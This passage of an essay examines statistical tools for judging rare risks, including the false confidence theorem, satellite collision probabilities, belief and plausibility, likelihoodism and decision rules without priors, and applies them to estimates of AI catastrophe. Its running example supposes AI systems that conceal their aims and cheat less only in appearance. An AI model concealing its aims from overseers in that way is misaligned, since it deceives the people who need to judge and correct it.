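If the satellites are heading for a direct hit, D comes entirely from tracking error, and the second factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Operators who act only when the collision probability is above a threshold t will therefore miss a share 2tS²/R² of direct hits. With a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, they detect 91.2% of direct hits if the errors are ten times the combined radius and 64.8% if they are twenty times. Above about 34 times, they detect none. Balch and colleagues report the same three rates. Operators with a lower threshold would detect more direct hits, but they too would detect none if the errors were large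 enough.

Balch and colleagues proved that this can happen with any method that turns data into a probability distribution over a continuous unknown quantity. For any probability short of certainty, such as 99.9%, and any frequency, such as 99% of the time, there is a false claim to which the method will give at least that probability at least that often.

This is because a region around the true value can be so small that the method nearly always gives it a probability below 0.1%. The claim that the true value lies outside the region is false, but the method nearly always gives it a probability above 99.9%, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

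The same happens with the AI system's 300 trials. Suppose its failure chance θ is exactly 0.5%, and consider the claim that θ lies outside the range 0.4999% to 0.5001%. Someone with a uniform prior will give this false claim a probability of more than 99.9%, however many failures they see.

That example would trouble few Bayesians. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the theorem exposes a common error, but one commenter replied that it restates something familiar about small sets. After a shot, we can draw a circle around the bullet hole so small that we would have been almost certain beforehand that the bullet would land outside it. Another commenter observed that someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's lottery numbers can still safely predict that their own ticket won't win.

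Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, partly concedes this. He calls the existence of such false claims "obvious" in a certain sense, and thinks this is partly why most statisticians haven't taken the theorem very seriously. But he shows that the problem also affects claims people care about, including the claim that two satellites will miss each other.

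Errors in the tracking data tend to make the estimated distance larger than the true one. If two satellites are on course for a direct hit, any error makes them appear to miss. A Bayesian who starts with a flat prior over positions then spreads the probability further around the estimate, which pushes the distance up again. Suppose the true distance and the standard deviation of the errors are both 1. The Bayesian will then assign a probability above 60% to the false claim that the distance is greater than 1, whatever the data. A claim such as "the other satellite will pass on the left" doesn't have this problem, since errors to the left and right balance out. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, likewise found that the more extreme cases of false confidence involve quantities such as distance, which combine several unknowns in a non-linear way.

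Bayesians can still defend the low collision probability. If their prior matches how often satellites really collide, then about 1 in 20,000 of the encounters to which they assign a probability of 1 in 20,000 will end in a collision. Balch and colleagues instead ask how many collisions will come from encounters that the operators had considered safe. The answer may be nearly all of them, even if the Bayesians' probabilities are perfectly accurate on average.

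People can check the prior for satellite collisions against a long record of close approaches, nearly all of them harmless. We have no such record for AI, so a low p(doom) is harder to interpret. Two experts may both say 0.1%, one after finding strong evidence that AI systems are controllable, and the other without any evidence of safety, because most imaginable disasters never happen.

The LessWrong post adds that guessed likelihoods can have the same fault. It criticises an analysis of the origin of COVID-19 that gave a particular genetic insertion a 10% probability if the virus came from a laboratory. The analysts chose this figure mainly because they didn't know how researchers would have made the change. If the true figure was 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio was wrong by a factor of 100. A guess at how probable the evidence is under a theory of AI catastrophe could easily be wrong by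 as much.

### Ellipsoids and significance tests

Balch and colleagues' remedy uses a confidence region for each satellite, an ellipsoid that contains the satellite's true position in, say, 95% of cases. Operators move their satellite whenever its ellipsoid overlaps the other satellite's. If two satellites collide although their ellipsoids didn't overlap, at least one ellipsoid didn't contain its satellite. If each ellipsoid fails in this way with probability α, operators who follow the rule will have an unexpected collision in at most 2α of encounters. Ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations in every direction have an α of 0.113%, which caps the risk at 0.227%.

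Another remedy is a significance test of the hypothesis that the satellites will collide. Elkantassi and Davison (2021) developed such a test for the miss distance in *Satellite conjunction assessment*. In the example with an estimated distance of 200 metres, the p-value is 0.000003 if the tracking errors are 40 metres, 0.10 if they are 140 metres and 0.49 if they are 5,000 metres. Worse data therefore make the hypothesis harder to reject, as one would hope.

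Elkantassi and Davison also found that their method closely approximates a Bayesian analysis with a default prior. This suggests that some of the trouble comes from the flat prior over positions rather than from probability itself. A flat prior over positions isn't flat over distances, because there is more space far from a satellite than near it.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual Bayesian calculation misleads but see no need to give up probability distributions. They use a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but whose intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. In one of their examples, the satellites collide if the distance is below 2.00. The true distance is 1.99, but the estimate is 5.00 with a standard deviation of 2.50. The Bayesian method gives a collision a probability of just under 5%,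 while the confidence distribution gives it 22%. However, they say their method avoids false confidence "at least" for claims that the distance lies in some interval, which is weaker than a guarantee for every claim.

Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulini and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, compared the significance test with the collision probability on NASA data in 2025. They kept 76,225 records of close approaches, each from about 12 hours before the objects were closest. (They describe the tested hypothesis in two opposite ways, but their p-value is small when the estimated distance is large, so it tests for a collision.)

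They proved that the p-value is never smaller than the collision probability. A straight line that just touches the circle in which the satellites would collide has the whole circle on one side. The p-value is the share of the bell curve on that side, and the collision probability is the share inside the circle, which can't be larger. As tracking errors grow, the p-value approaches one half while the collision probability approaches zero.

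With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for both measures, the two methods gave the same result for 83% of encounters. The collision probability flagged 315 encounters as dangerous, while the p-value flagged all of these and another 11,261. When Elkantassi and colleagues raised the p-value threshold to 10%, it flagged 5,246 encounters and left out 79 of the original 315. They call these 79 "missed detections", but none of the encounters in the data led to a collision, so the term means only that the two methods gave different results.

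### NASA analysts' defence of collision probability

Ellipsoids lead to many unnecessary manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 encounters involving twelve NASA spacecraft. One day before the closest approach, a rule based on the collision probability would have required 33 manoeuvres, while a rule that kept a 95% error ellipse clear of the collision circle would have required 335. A third rule, which assumed whatever size of tracking error gives the highest collision probability (1 in 270 in our example), would have required 75.

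Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, repeated the exercise with a three-standard-deviation ellipse and data up to 2023. Half a day before closest approach, a spacecraft in a higher orbit would have had about 75 alarms a year instead of one, and a spacecraft in a lower orbit about 248 instead of eight. Hejduk and Snow think satellite operators couldn't cope with this many alarms. Manoeuvres use fuel, interrupt scientific work and sometimes go wrong.

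The analysts therefore prefer to assume a miss unless there is good evidence of a collision. They point out that operators already accept a great deal of risk from objects they can't see. By one NASA estimate, low Earth orbit contains about 300,000 objects large enough to disable a satellite, and tracking networks follow only about 25,000 of them. Hejduk and Snow find it inconsistent to make large manoeuvres because of vague data about one object while doing nothing about the many objects for which there are no data.

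This seems a good reason not to move a satellite every time its position is uncertain, but it doesn't make a diluted probability evidence of safety. Hejduk and colleagues accept this, and their table of outcomes lists "No Conclusion" for a low collision probability that comes from large errors. Their defence also relies on a prior, because assuming a miss is reasonable only if most encounters are harmless. Hejduk and Snow themselves compare choosing the expected outcome as the default to choosing a Bayesian prior. They have good grounds for this prior, because thousands of harmless encounters are on record.

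### Belief and Plausibility

Evidence theory lets a person give little support to a collision without giving strong support to a miss. The statistician Arthur Dempster began it in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in a 1976 book. A person using it divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among claims. Some of the mass can go to a vague claim, such as "the satellites will either collide or miss", which favors neither outcome.

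The Belief in a claim is the total mass on claims that imply it. Its Plausibility is the total mass on claims compatible with it, so

Plausibility(A) = 1 − Belief(not A)

If all the mass is on fully specific outcomes, Belief and Plausibility are equal, and both are ordinary probabilities.

We can turn a 95% confidence region into Beliefs by giving a Belief of 0.95 to every claim that is true throughout the region and 0 to every other claim, except those certain to be true. With tracking errors of 40 metres, the region around the estimated position lies well outside the collision circle, so a miss has a Belief of 0.95 and a collision has a Plausibility of 0.05. With errors of 2,000 metres, the region includes both collisions and misses, so each has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1.

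Balch and colleagues call a method valid if the probability that it gives a false claim a Belief of 1 − α or more is at most α. Confidence regions meet this condition. A 95% confidence region can give a false claim a Belief of 0.95 only if it fails to contain the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time.

### Lohn's proposal for AI

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET brief, proposes Belief and Plausibility as additions to p(doom). Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and he illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. We have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

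- The Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star.
- The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might have stars too.
- A reasonable probability might be 1/3, the share of stars among the sides we have seen.

Lohn writes an expert's view of AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the support for catastrophe, N is the support against it, and I is the remaining ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. The Belief in catastrophe is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

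Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% might have the triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to have no ignorance and considers catastrophe fairly implausible. The second has almost no evidence either way and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.997. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell these experts apart. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

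The answers might explain some disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median probability was 25% among concerned forecasters and 0.1% among sceptics. Lohn points out that, in principle, the concerned group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little support for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. Lohn doubts that they think this, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

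### From triplets to probabilities

To get a probability from a triplet, Lohn uses

p = C / (C + N)

This formula gives 1/3 for the die and 25% for both of the experts above. As he admits in a footnote, it treats ignorance as a uniform prior that gives catastrophe a probability of 50%. If we treat the support for and against catastrophe as likelihoods in the ratio 1 to 3, someone who starts at 50% ends up at 25%, but someone who starts at 1% ends up at 0.3%.

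A common method in evidence theory instead converts a triplet to a probability by dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The expert with no ignorance stays at 25%, but the very ignorant one moves to 49.9%. With no evidence, this method gives 50%, while Lohn's formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Converting a triplet to a probability therefore requires a prior, even though the triplet itself doesn't.

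### Combining two experts

Lohn then supposes that two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are support against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying the experts' masses gives

- both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
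- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales the remaining mass up to total 1, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Because no ignorance remains, the Plausibility is also 0.042. Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so the Belief is 0.03 and the Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

Lohn also calculates what happens if the 85% and 80% represent ignorance, or if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

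| What the analyst assumes | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| The remainder is support against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The remainder is support against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Support against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Support against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

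Logarithmic pooling, in the last row, is a kind of averaging for experts whose views aren't independent.

The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 and a Plausibility from 0.042 to 1. Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming". For example, under Dempster's rule, lowering the reliability assigned to the experts from 100% to 30% nearly doubles the Belief in catastrophe, although both experts thought a catastrophe unlikely.

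The figure of 0.042 also contains a prior. When neither expert assigns any belief to ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, 15/85 and 20/80, to get odds of 0.044, or a probability of 0.042. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and each found independent evidence against catastrophe. But if both had started at 1%, they would have needed independent evidence favouring catastrophe by about 17 to 1 and 25 to 1 to reach 15% and 20%. Together this evidence would raise the probability from 1% to 81%.

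The result of Dempster's rule can also depend on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. This example adapts a well-known objection by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One expert puts a mass of 0.99 on a catastrophe from people misusing AI and 0.01 on no catastrophe. Another puts 0.99 on a catastrophe from AI escaping control and 0.01 on no catastrophe. No catastrophe is the only outcome to which both experts give any support, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 1. If we first merge the two kinds of catastrophe, both experts support catastrophe with 0.99, and the rule gives it a Belief of 0.9999. Yager's rule is safer when the two kinds are kept separate, because it puts 0.9999 on ignorance.

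Even a perfect combination rule would only combine the experts' guesses. Lohn admits that probabilities and Beliefs are both "attempts to quantify the unknowable" and that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities. He sees clearer communication as the main benefit of using Beliefs. That seems the strongest part of his proposal, because a policymaker can learn a lot from separate answers about the evidence for and against catastrophe without combining them.

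Plausibility may be less useful on its own. Lohn suggests that very high values could motivate more aggressive policy, but a high Plausibility can result from ignorance alone. If we know almost nothing about AI's future, "AI causes a catastrophe" and "AI prevents one" both have a Plausibility close to 1. Hejduk and Snow make a similar complaint about satellites. Untracked debris makes a collision plausible at all times, so we couldn't use a strict plausibility rule to show that any manoeuvre makes a satellite safer.

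### Shafer's link between Plausibility and likelihood

Analysts could calculate Beliefs from data instead of asking experts for them. In his 1976 book, Shafer proposed making the Plausibility of each specific hypothesis proportional to its likelihood (Giang and Shenoy, 2004, *Decision Making on the Sole Basis of Statistical Likelihood*). The best-fitting hypothesis gets a Plausibility of 1, so every other specific hypothesis gets its relative likelihood. A composite hypothesis gets the Plausibility of its best-fitting member.

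After 300 clean trials, the claim that the AI system's failure chance is at least 1% has a Plausibility of 0.049. The opposite claim, that the chance is below 1%, therefore has a Belief of 0.951. This calculation needs only the statistical model, not a prior or an expert's guess.

Shafer's method can also handle a composite hypothesis such as "AI will cause a catastrophe". In the earlier example, the news that newer models cheat less had a probability of 0.9 if AI systems are concealing their aims, 0.5 if there will be no catastrophe and 0.2 if the danger is open misbehaviour. Dividing by the highest value gives Plausibilities of 1, 0.56 and 0.22. Shafer gets the masses from the gaps between these numbers:

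- 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 on concealment alone
- 0.56 − 0.22 = 0.33 (after rounding) on "concealment or no catastrophe"
- 0.22 on all three possibilities together

Catastrophe therefore has a Belief of 0.44 and a Plausibility of 1, while no catastrophe has a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 0.56. Nobody had to say how probable concealment is compared with open misbehaviour. But leaving this out favours any composite hypothesis that includes a theory made to fit the evidence. In Royall's card example, whatever card is drawn, some trick deck makes it 52 times as likely as a normal deck does, so Shafer's method gives a Belief of 98% to the claim that the deck is a trick deck. When the deck is normal, this false claim still gets 98% every time, so the method fails Balch and colleagues' test of validity.

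Shafer later withdrew the proposal for another reason: it didn't fit with Dempster's rule. Suppose one study favours hypothesis A over B by 2 to 1, and an independent study favours B over A by 2 to 1. If we multiply the likelihoods, the two studies cancel out, and both hypotheses have a Plausibility of 1 and a Belief of 0.

If we instead convert each study before combining them, the first gives a mass of 0.5 to A and 0.5 to "A or B", and the second gives 0.5 to B and 0.5 to "A or B". Dempster's rule discards the conflicting mass of 0.25 and rescales the rest, which leaves a third each on A, B and "A or B". A and B then each have a Belief of 1/3 and a Plausibility of 2/3. The result therefore depends on whether we treat the same evidence as one study or two.

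Giang and Shenoy report that the statistician Peter Walley later attributed the inconsistency to Dempster's rule. He showed that the rule conflicts with the likelihood principle, which makes it unsuitable for combining statistical evidence, and that Shafer's link works consistently with a different rule. Multiplying the likelihoods first and then converting the product also avoids the inconsistency.

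Plausibility is then the same as relative likelihood, so it adds no information beyond the likelihoods. Without further evidence, the likelihood curve for h, the chance of catastrophe once AI reaches the dangerous capability, is flat. The claims "h is below 1%" and "h is above 99%" therefore both have a Plausibility of 1 and a Belief of 0.

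## Whether likelihoods alone can guide belief

Likelihoods can fail to determine what to believe even when the evidence is very strong, as they do when the likelihood curve is flat.

Suppose a tuberculosis test is positive for 99% of people who have the disease and 1% of people who don't. A randomly chosen person in England tests positive. The likelihood ratio is 99 in favour of tuberculosis, about three times Royall's threshold for strong evidence. As a rough prior, we can use the roughly 9.2 people in 100,000 who get the disease in England each year. If 100,000 people took the test, it would be positive for about 9 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without it. The probability that the person who tested positive has tuberculosis is therefore only about 0.9%.

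If nobody knows how common tuberculosis is, the likelihood ratio is still 99, but the probability of disease could be almost anything. It is 50% if 1 person in 100 has tuberculosis and 92% if 1 in 10 does.

### Sober's answer

Sober thinks a doctor in this position should suspend judgement. He accepts Bayes' rule when someone can defend the prior with data, such as the incidence of tuberculosis. Otherwise, he thinks the doctor should report what the evidence supports and stop asking what to believe. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein made the same distinction when he defined a Bayesian as someone willing to use a controversial prior, rather than anyone who uses one.

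Sober thinks general scientific theories lack defensible priors. If God had chosen the laws of nature by drawing balls from an urn, with a theory written on each ball, the contents of the urn would give us a prior for general relativity. But we don't know what was in the urn, and nobody thinks theories become true this way.

A likelihoodist can't get around this by splitting the ratio into separate scores for the two hypotheses. According to *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015), likelihoodists treat the ratio as the end point of the analysis because support for A over B can't be divided into support for each. Sober's silence about what to believe has one exception, which is that we can reject a hypothesis, whatever our prior was, if it gave the evidence a probability of zero. For example, a single failure refutes the claim that an AI system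 never fails.

Sober's position is consistent, but if we may form beliefs only where we have frequencies, we must suspend judgement about most of science, however well a theory has predicted the evidence.

### Gandenberger's argument

The philosopher Greg Gandenberger thinks likelihoodism's lack of direct guidance is too serious a drawback. In *Two Principles of Evidence and Their Implications for the Philosophy of Scientific Method* (2015), he wrote that we would like a statistical method to respect what the data mean as evidence, to guide belief or action directly, and to avoid inputs that have no basis in evidence. He argued that each school fails in one respect: frequentists violate the likelihood principle, likelihoodists offer no direct guidance, and Bayesians use priors.

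Gandenberger argued in *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014) that likelihoodists can't repair their failure, and he developed the argument in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016). The argument, whose second premise is the principle that Tokhadze singles out for criticism, runs roughly as follows.

1. A method that is adequate for science on its own must provide good norms of commitment, which are rules for what to believe about hypotheses or how far to rely on them.
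2. A norm based only on likelihoods must at least include some number r, greater than 1, such that for any two hypotheses A and B, we should believe A over B to some degree if our total evidence favours A by r to 1 or more.
3. Whatever r is, this norm sometimes requires an absurd belief.
4. Therefore no norm based only on likelihoods is a good one.
5. Therefore likelihoods alone can't provide an adequate method for science.

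The second premise requires very little, since r can be a billion and we need only believe A somewhat more than B, not believe that A is true.

Tokhadze illustrates the third premise with an example similar to one of Gandenberger's. A machine holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9. Each time we switch it on, it selects some, all or none of them. It may work at random, giving every ticket a 50% chance, or it may follow a fixed rule and select the same tickets every time. We switch it on once, and it selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8.

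There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible selections, so the probability of this one was 1/1,024 if the machine works at random and 1 if it always selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024 in favour of the fixed rule. If r is 1,000, we should now believe the fixed rule over randomness.

But any other selection would have favoured some other fixed rule just as strongly. A person who follows the norm knows before switching on the machine that they will end up believing in a fixed rule, even if the machine is random. Raising r doesn't prevent this, because we can add tickets. With n tickets the ratio is 2^n, so 20 tickets are enough to exceed an r of one million, and 30 to exceed an r of one billion.

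The machine resembles Royall's trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds. Royall could decline to believe in the trick deck because his prior for it was low, but someone who follows a norm of belief without priors can't give that reason.

Michael Lew, who defends likelihoods, discussed the deck with Gandenberger in the comments on Mayo's *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). Lew argued that we may compare likelihoods only within a single statistical model. If the model includes the trick deck, it should also include decks with 51 aces of diamonds and one other card, and a single ace favours the trick deck over these by only 52 to 51. Lew is right that we can learn little from one card, but the ace also favours the near-trick decks over the normal deck by 51 to 1, so a norm with an r of 50 would still have us believe in any of them over the normal deck. Lew didn't want to draw that conclusion.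 He conceded Gandenberger's main point when he called the law of likelihood "a one-trick pony" and said that a person needs other statistical tools to get from evidence to a conclusion.

Chugg and colleagues describe how researchers found that compression programs such as zip could substantially shorten some supposedly random strings of 0s and 1s produced by computers. Every bit saved doubles the likelihood ratio against fair coin flips, so a saving of 20 bits gives a ratio of about a million to one. The rival hypothesis is a probability distribution implied by the way zip encodes files. We can reasonably reject fair coin flips even though nobody should believe that this distribution produced the string.

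Gandenberger concluded that scientists should use Bayesian methods more widely, despite the difficulty of choosing priors. He allowed that frequentist methods may be permissible where people's prior beliefs are very indefinite, if using them helps research progress. Mayo rejects the choice he offers because she doesn't want statistics to tell her what to believe. She says she can know a claim is true and still think a particular test provides terrible evidence for it.

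### Tokhadze's reply

Tokhadze thinks the second premise is ambiguous. It could mean that a single r applies to every pair of hypotheses (the strong reading), or that every pair has some r, which can differ from pair to pair (the weak reading). The machine is a counterexample only to the strong reading, which Tokhadze sees no reason for a likelihoodist to accept.

For the machine, he suggests an r somewhere between 2^10 and 2^20. A single run then isn't enough to justify believing in a fixed rule, so we switch the machine on again. If it selects different tickets, it isn't following a fixed rule. If it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8 again, the ratio rises to 2^20, or about a million, and we should believe in the fixed rule, as most people would.

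The weak reading doesn't say how large r is for any particular pair, and Tokhadze agrees that it can't guide belief by itself. To find r, he follows the philosopher Wesley Salmon and uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. After the evidence E, A is more probable than B exactly when

P(E | A) / P(E | B) > P(B) / P(A)

The threshold r is therefore the ratio of the priors. To apply the rule, we need to know roughly how plausible A is relative to B, but not how probable either is. For example, the ratio is 1 whether both priors are 30% or both are 0.01%. Tokhadze thinks scientists can often estimate this ratio objectively from the theories' simplicity, explanatory scope, fruitfulness and overall record of prediction.

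His first example comes from neuroscience. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. One hypothesis is that pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response. Another is that people apply a single moral rule to both cases, one that permits flipping the switch but not pushing the person. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such dilemmas. Cases like the footbridge produced relatively more activity in regions associated with automatic emotion, and cases like the switch produced relatively more in regions associated with conscious reasoning.

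Tokhadze argues that these scans are more probable under the emotional hypothesis, since a single rule wouldn't explain why the two cases involve such different processes. He thinks we can conclude that the emotional hypothesis is now more probable than the single-rule one, even if we have no idea how probable either is and a third hypothesis might predict the scans better than both.

This seems right if the two hypotheses started out about equal. But Tokhadze gives no figure for the likelihood ratio or the ratio of priors. If the scans favour the emotional hypothesis by 3 to 1, someone who had considered the single-rule hypothesis twice as plausible should now favour the emotional one, but someone who had considered it five times as plausible should not.

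Tokhadze uses the other example to show a limit of his method. Physicists have found that life could not exist if certain constants of nature had been slightly different. Some philosophers think this fact is about equally probable whether God designed the universe or there are very many universes with different constants. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so the comparison depends entirely on the priors. Some philosophers find a multiverse stranger than God, while most non-theists would say the reverse. He sees no neutral way to decide between them and admits that there are many such cases in philosophy and science.

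He also restricts his method to specific hypotheses and leaves composite ones aside.

### Is "roughly equally plausible" a prior?

A judgement that two hypotheses are about equally plausible before the evidence functions as a prior, because it takes the place of the priors in Bayes' rule. Two people who disagree about it can reach opposite conclusions from the same likelihoods. Gandenberger claimed that we can't get from likelihoods to beliefs without priors. Tokhadze's method is consistent with that claim, but it shows that a less demanding kind of prior is sometimes enough.

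In the machine example, the threshold gives sensible results because it contains a sensible prior. Suppose someone gives randomness a 50% prior and divides the other 50% equally among the 1,024 fixed rules. Randomness is then 1,024 times as probable as any one rule, which is the lower limit of Tokhadze's range for r. After the first run, randomness is still at 50%, and the rule "always 0, 4, 6 and 8" has the other 50%. A second identical run favours the rule by 1,024 to 1.

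One could object that a comparison isn't a probability. Comparativists hold that being more confident in one claim than in another is more fundamental than having a numerical degree of belief, a view Elliott discusses in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*. Eva's *Comparative Learning* (2023) examines a rule for revising such comparisons when new evidence arrives. Comparisons without numbers are sometimes enough. If A was at least as plausible as B beforehand, and the evidence is more probable under A, then A is now more plausible than B. But if A was less plausible beforehand, we need to know by how much, and a ranking doesn't include that.

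The ratio of two priors is also easier to defend than the priors themselves. Tokhadze mentions physicists considering three theories of quantum gravity and the possibility that all three are wrong. If they give these four options equal probabilities, each theory gets 1/4, and if someone proposes another theory, each gets 1/5. The ratio between any two of the original theories is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't depend on how many rivals nobody has thought of yet. It can still depend on how we count versions of a theory. If one theory comes in two versions and we consider each as plausible as the rival theory, the ratio becomes 2, but this matters little when the evidence favours one side by 50 to 1.

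It is harder to show that the ratio is objective. Simplicity and explanatory scope have no set scale, and a theory can do well on one and badly on the other. In the LessWrong essay on AI catastrophe, the choice of programming language affected which futures counted as simpler. A theory's record of prediction is a better guide, but we must leave the new evidence out of that record to avoid counting it twice.

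We also can't tell from a likelihood ratio when the judgement is badly wrong. A doctor who didn't know the incidence of tuberculosis might think a person is about as likely to have the disease as not. After a positive test, the doctor would be 99% sure the person had tuberculosis, when the correct figure is 0.9%.

A safer approach is to calculate which priors lead to which conclusion. After the positive test, tuberculosis is more probable than not if the prior was above 1%, and less probable than not if it was below. Checking a conclusion against a range of priors is called robust Bayesian analysis. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf endorse James Berger and Robert Wolpert's view that this seems to be the only satisfactory method of analysis based on the likelihood principle.

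### Two theories of AI risk

In the earlier example, the news that newer models cheat less had an invented probability of 0.9 if AI systems conceal their aims and 0.2 if the danger is open misbehaviour. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4.5 in favour of concealment. Concealment is now the more probable of the two theories if we previously considered it more than about 22% (1/4.5) as probable as open misbehaviour. Many people could agree that it was without having a p(doom).

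They could still disagree completely about whether a catastrophe will happen. The table shows two people who consider the theories equally plausible beforehand and both give the news a probability of 0.5 if there will be no catastrophe.

| | Worried person | Unworried person |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for each theory | 40% | 0.1% |
| Concealment after the news | 67% | 0.18% |
| Open misbehaviour after the news | 15% | 0.04% |
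| Any catastrophe, before the news | 80% | 0.2% |
| Any catastrophe, after the news | 81% | 0.22% |

Both now consider concealment 4.5 times as probable as open misbehaviour. This could help them decide which danger to study first, but they still disagree as much as before about how much danger there is.

People may not even agree that two theories are roughly equally plausible. The final medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 20% and 0.12%, are odds of about 1 to 4 and 1 to 830. Suppose two people start with these odds on a theory A against its rival B. Evidence that favours A by 10 to 1 would lead the first person to favour A by 2.5 to 1, but the second would still favour B by 83 to 1. Both would favour A only if the likelihood ratio were above 830, and tests of today's AI systems will rarely produce a ratio that large unless the two theories predict very different results.

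Tokhadze's method doesn't apply to a likelihood ratio that compares "AI will cause a catastrophe" with "it won't", because both hypotheses are composite. Readers should ask for the weights behind such a ratio before drawing even a comparative conclusion from it.

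## Making decisions without a prior

A company that can't say how dangerous its AI system is must still decide whether to release it. Statisticians have proposed several rules for making such decisions without a prior. These rules can lead to choices that differ as much as those of people with different priors, even when the evidence is the same.

### Deploy or delay

Suppose the company can either deploy the system that passed 300 trials without a failure or delay it for further work. Deployment has an expected loss of θ × L, where θ is the system's chance of failing on each use and L is the loss if it failed on every use. Delay costs a fixed amount D. If the system will be used 1,000 times and each failure costs $100,000, L is $100 million. If delay costs $200,000, D/L is 0.2%.

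If a company knew θ, it would deploy when θ was below D/L, so the break-even failure chance is 0.2%. We can compare rules by how high D/L must be before each one favours deployment.

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, studied the minimax rule, which chooses the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the company always delays, it loses D whatever θ is. If D is below L, any plan that sometimes leads to deployment has an expected loss above D for some values of θ above D/L, so a company that follows minimax will never deploy, even after a billion clean trials. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, recalls that Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore all the evidence they collect.

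The company could instead act as if θ were equal to its 95% upper confidence bound, 0.99%, and deploy only if D/L were above that. Kent similarly asked whether we would go ahead with particle colliders if the risk were exactly as high as the bound. *Likelihood decision functions* (Cattaneo, 2013) describes a general version in which we discard every hypothesis whose relative likelihood is below some cutoff and apply minimax to the rest. For a clean record, a cutoff of 1/20 gives the same 0.99%.

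A Bayesian company would compare D/L with its posterior mean for θ, which is 0.33% under a uniform prior and 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior.

Cattaneo prefers another rule, which keeps every hypothesis but gives less weight to those that fit the evidence badly. We multiply the loss of an action under each hypothesis by the relative likelihood of that hypothesis, and choose the action whose largest weighted loss is smallest. Delay costs D under every hypothesis, including the best-fitting one, so its largest weighted loss is D. For deployment we need the maximum of

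θL × (1 − θ)^300

The product is small when θ is near zero, because the loss is small, and when θ is large, because the likelihood is small. It peaks at θ = 1/301, where it equals 0.0012 × L. The company should therefore deploy if D/L is above 0.12%.

The table gives the break-even points after a clean record and, for comparison, after one failure in 300 trials.

| Rule | D/L needed after 0 failures | D/L needed after 1 failure |
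|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 100% | 100% |
| Act on the 95% upper bound | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| Uniform prior | 0.33% | 0.66% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.17% | 0.50% |
| Minimise the largest plausibility-weighted loss | 0.12% | 0.49% |
| Act on the best-fitting θ | anything above 0 | 0.33% |

With D/L at 0.2%, the company would deploy after a clean record if it used the Jeffreys prior or Cattaneo's rule, and delay if it used the uniform prior or the upper bound.

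### How cautious is Cattaneo's rule?

Although Cattaneo's rule is based on the largest weighted loss, it is bolder here than a Bayesian analysis with either of the usual "ignorant" priors. A Beta(a, 1) prior leads to the same choice as the rule if a is about 0.37, because the posterior mean after 300 clean trials, a/(a + 301), is then 0.12%. This prior gives a probability of 7.8% that θ is below 0.1%, compared with 2% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.1% under the uniform one. A company that follows the rule needs no prior, but it acts like a Bayesian who was fairly optimistic before the trials began.

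No single prior matches the rule for every number of trials. The matching value of a is 0.67 after one clean trial and 0.40 after ten, and it approaches 1/e (about 0.37) as the number of clean trials grows. With no trials, the likelihood function is flat and the rule is the same as minimax, so the company would delay whenever D was below L.

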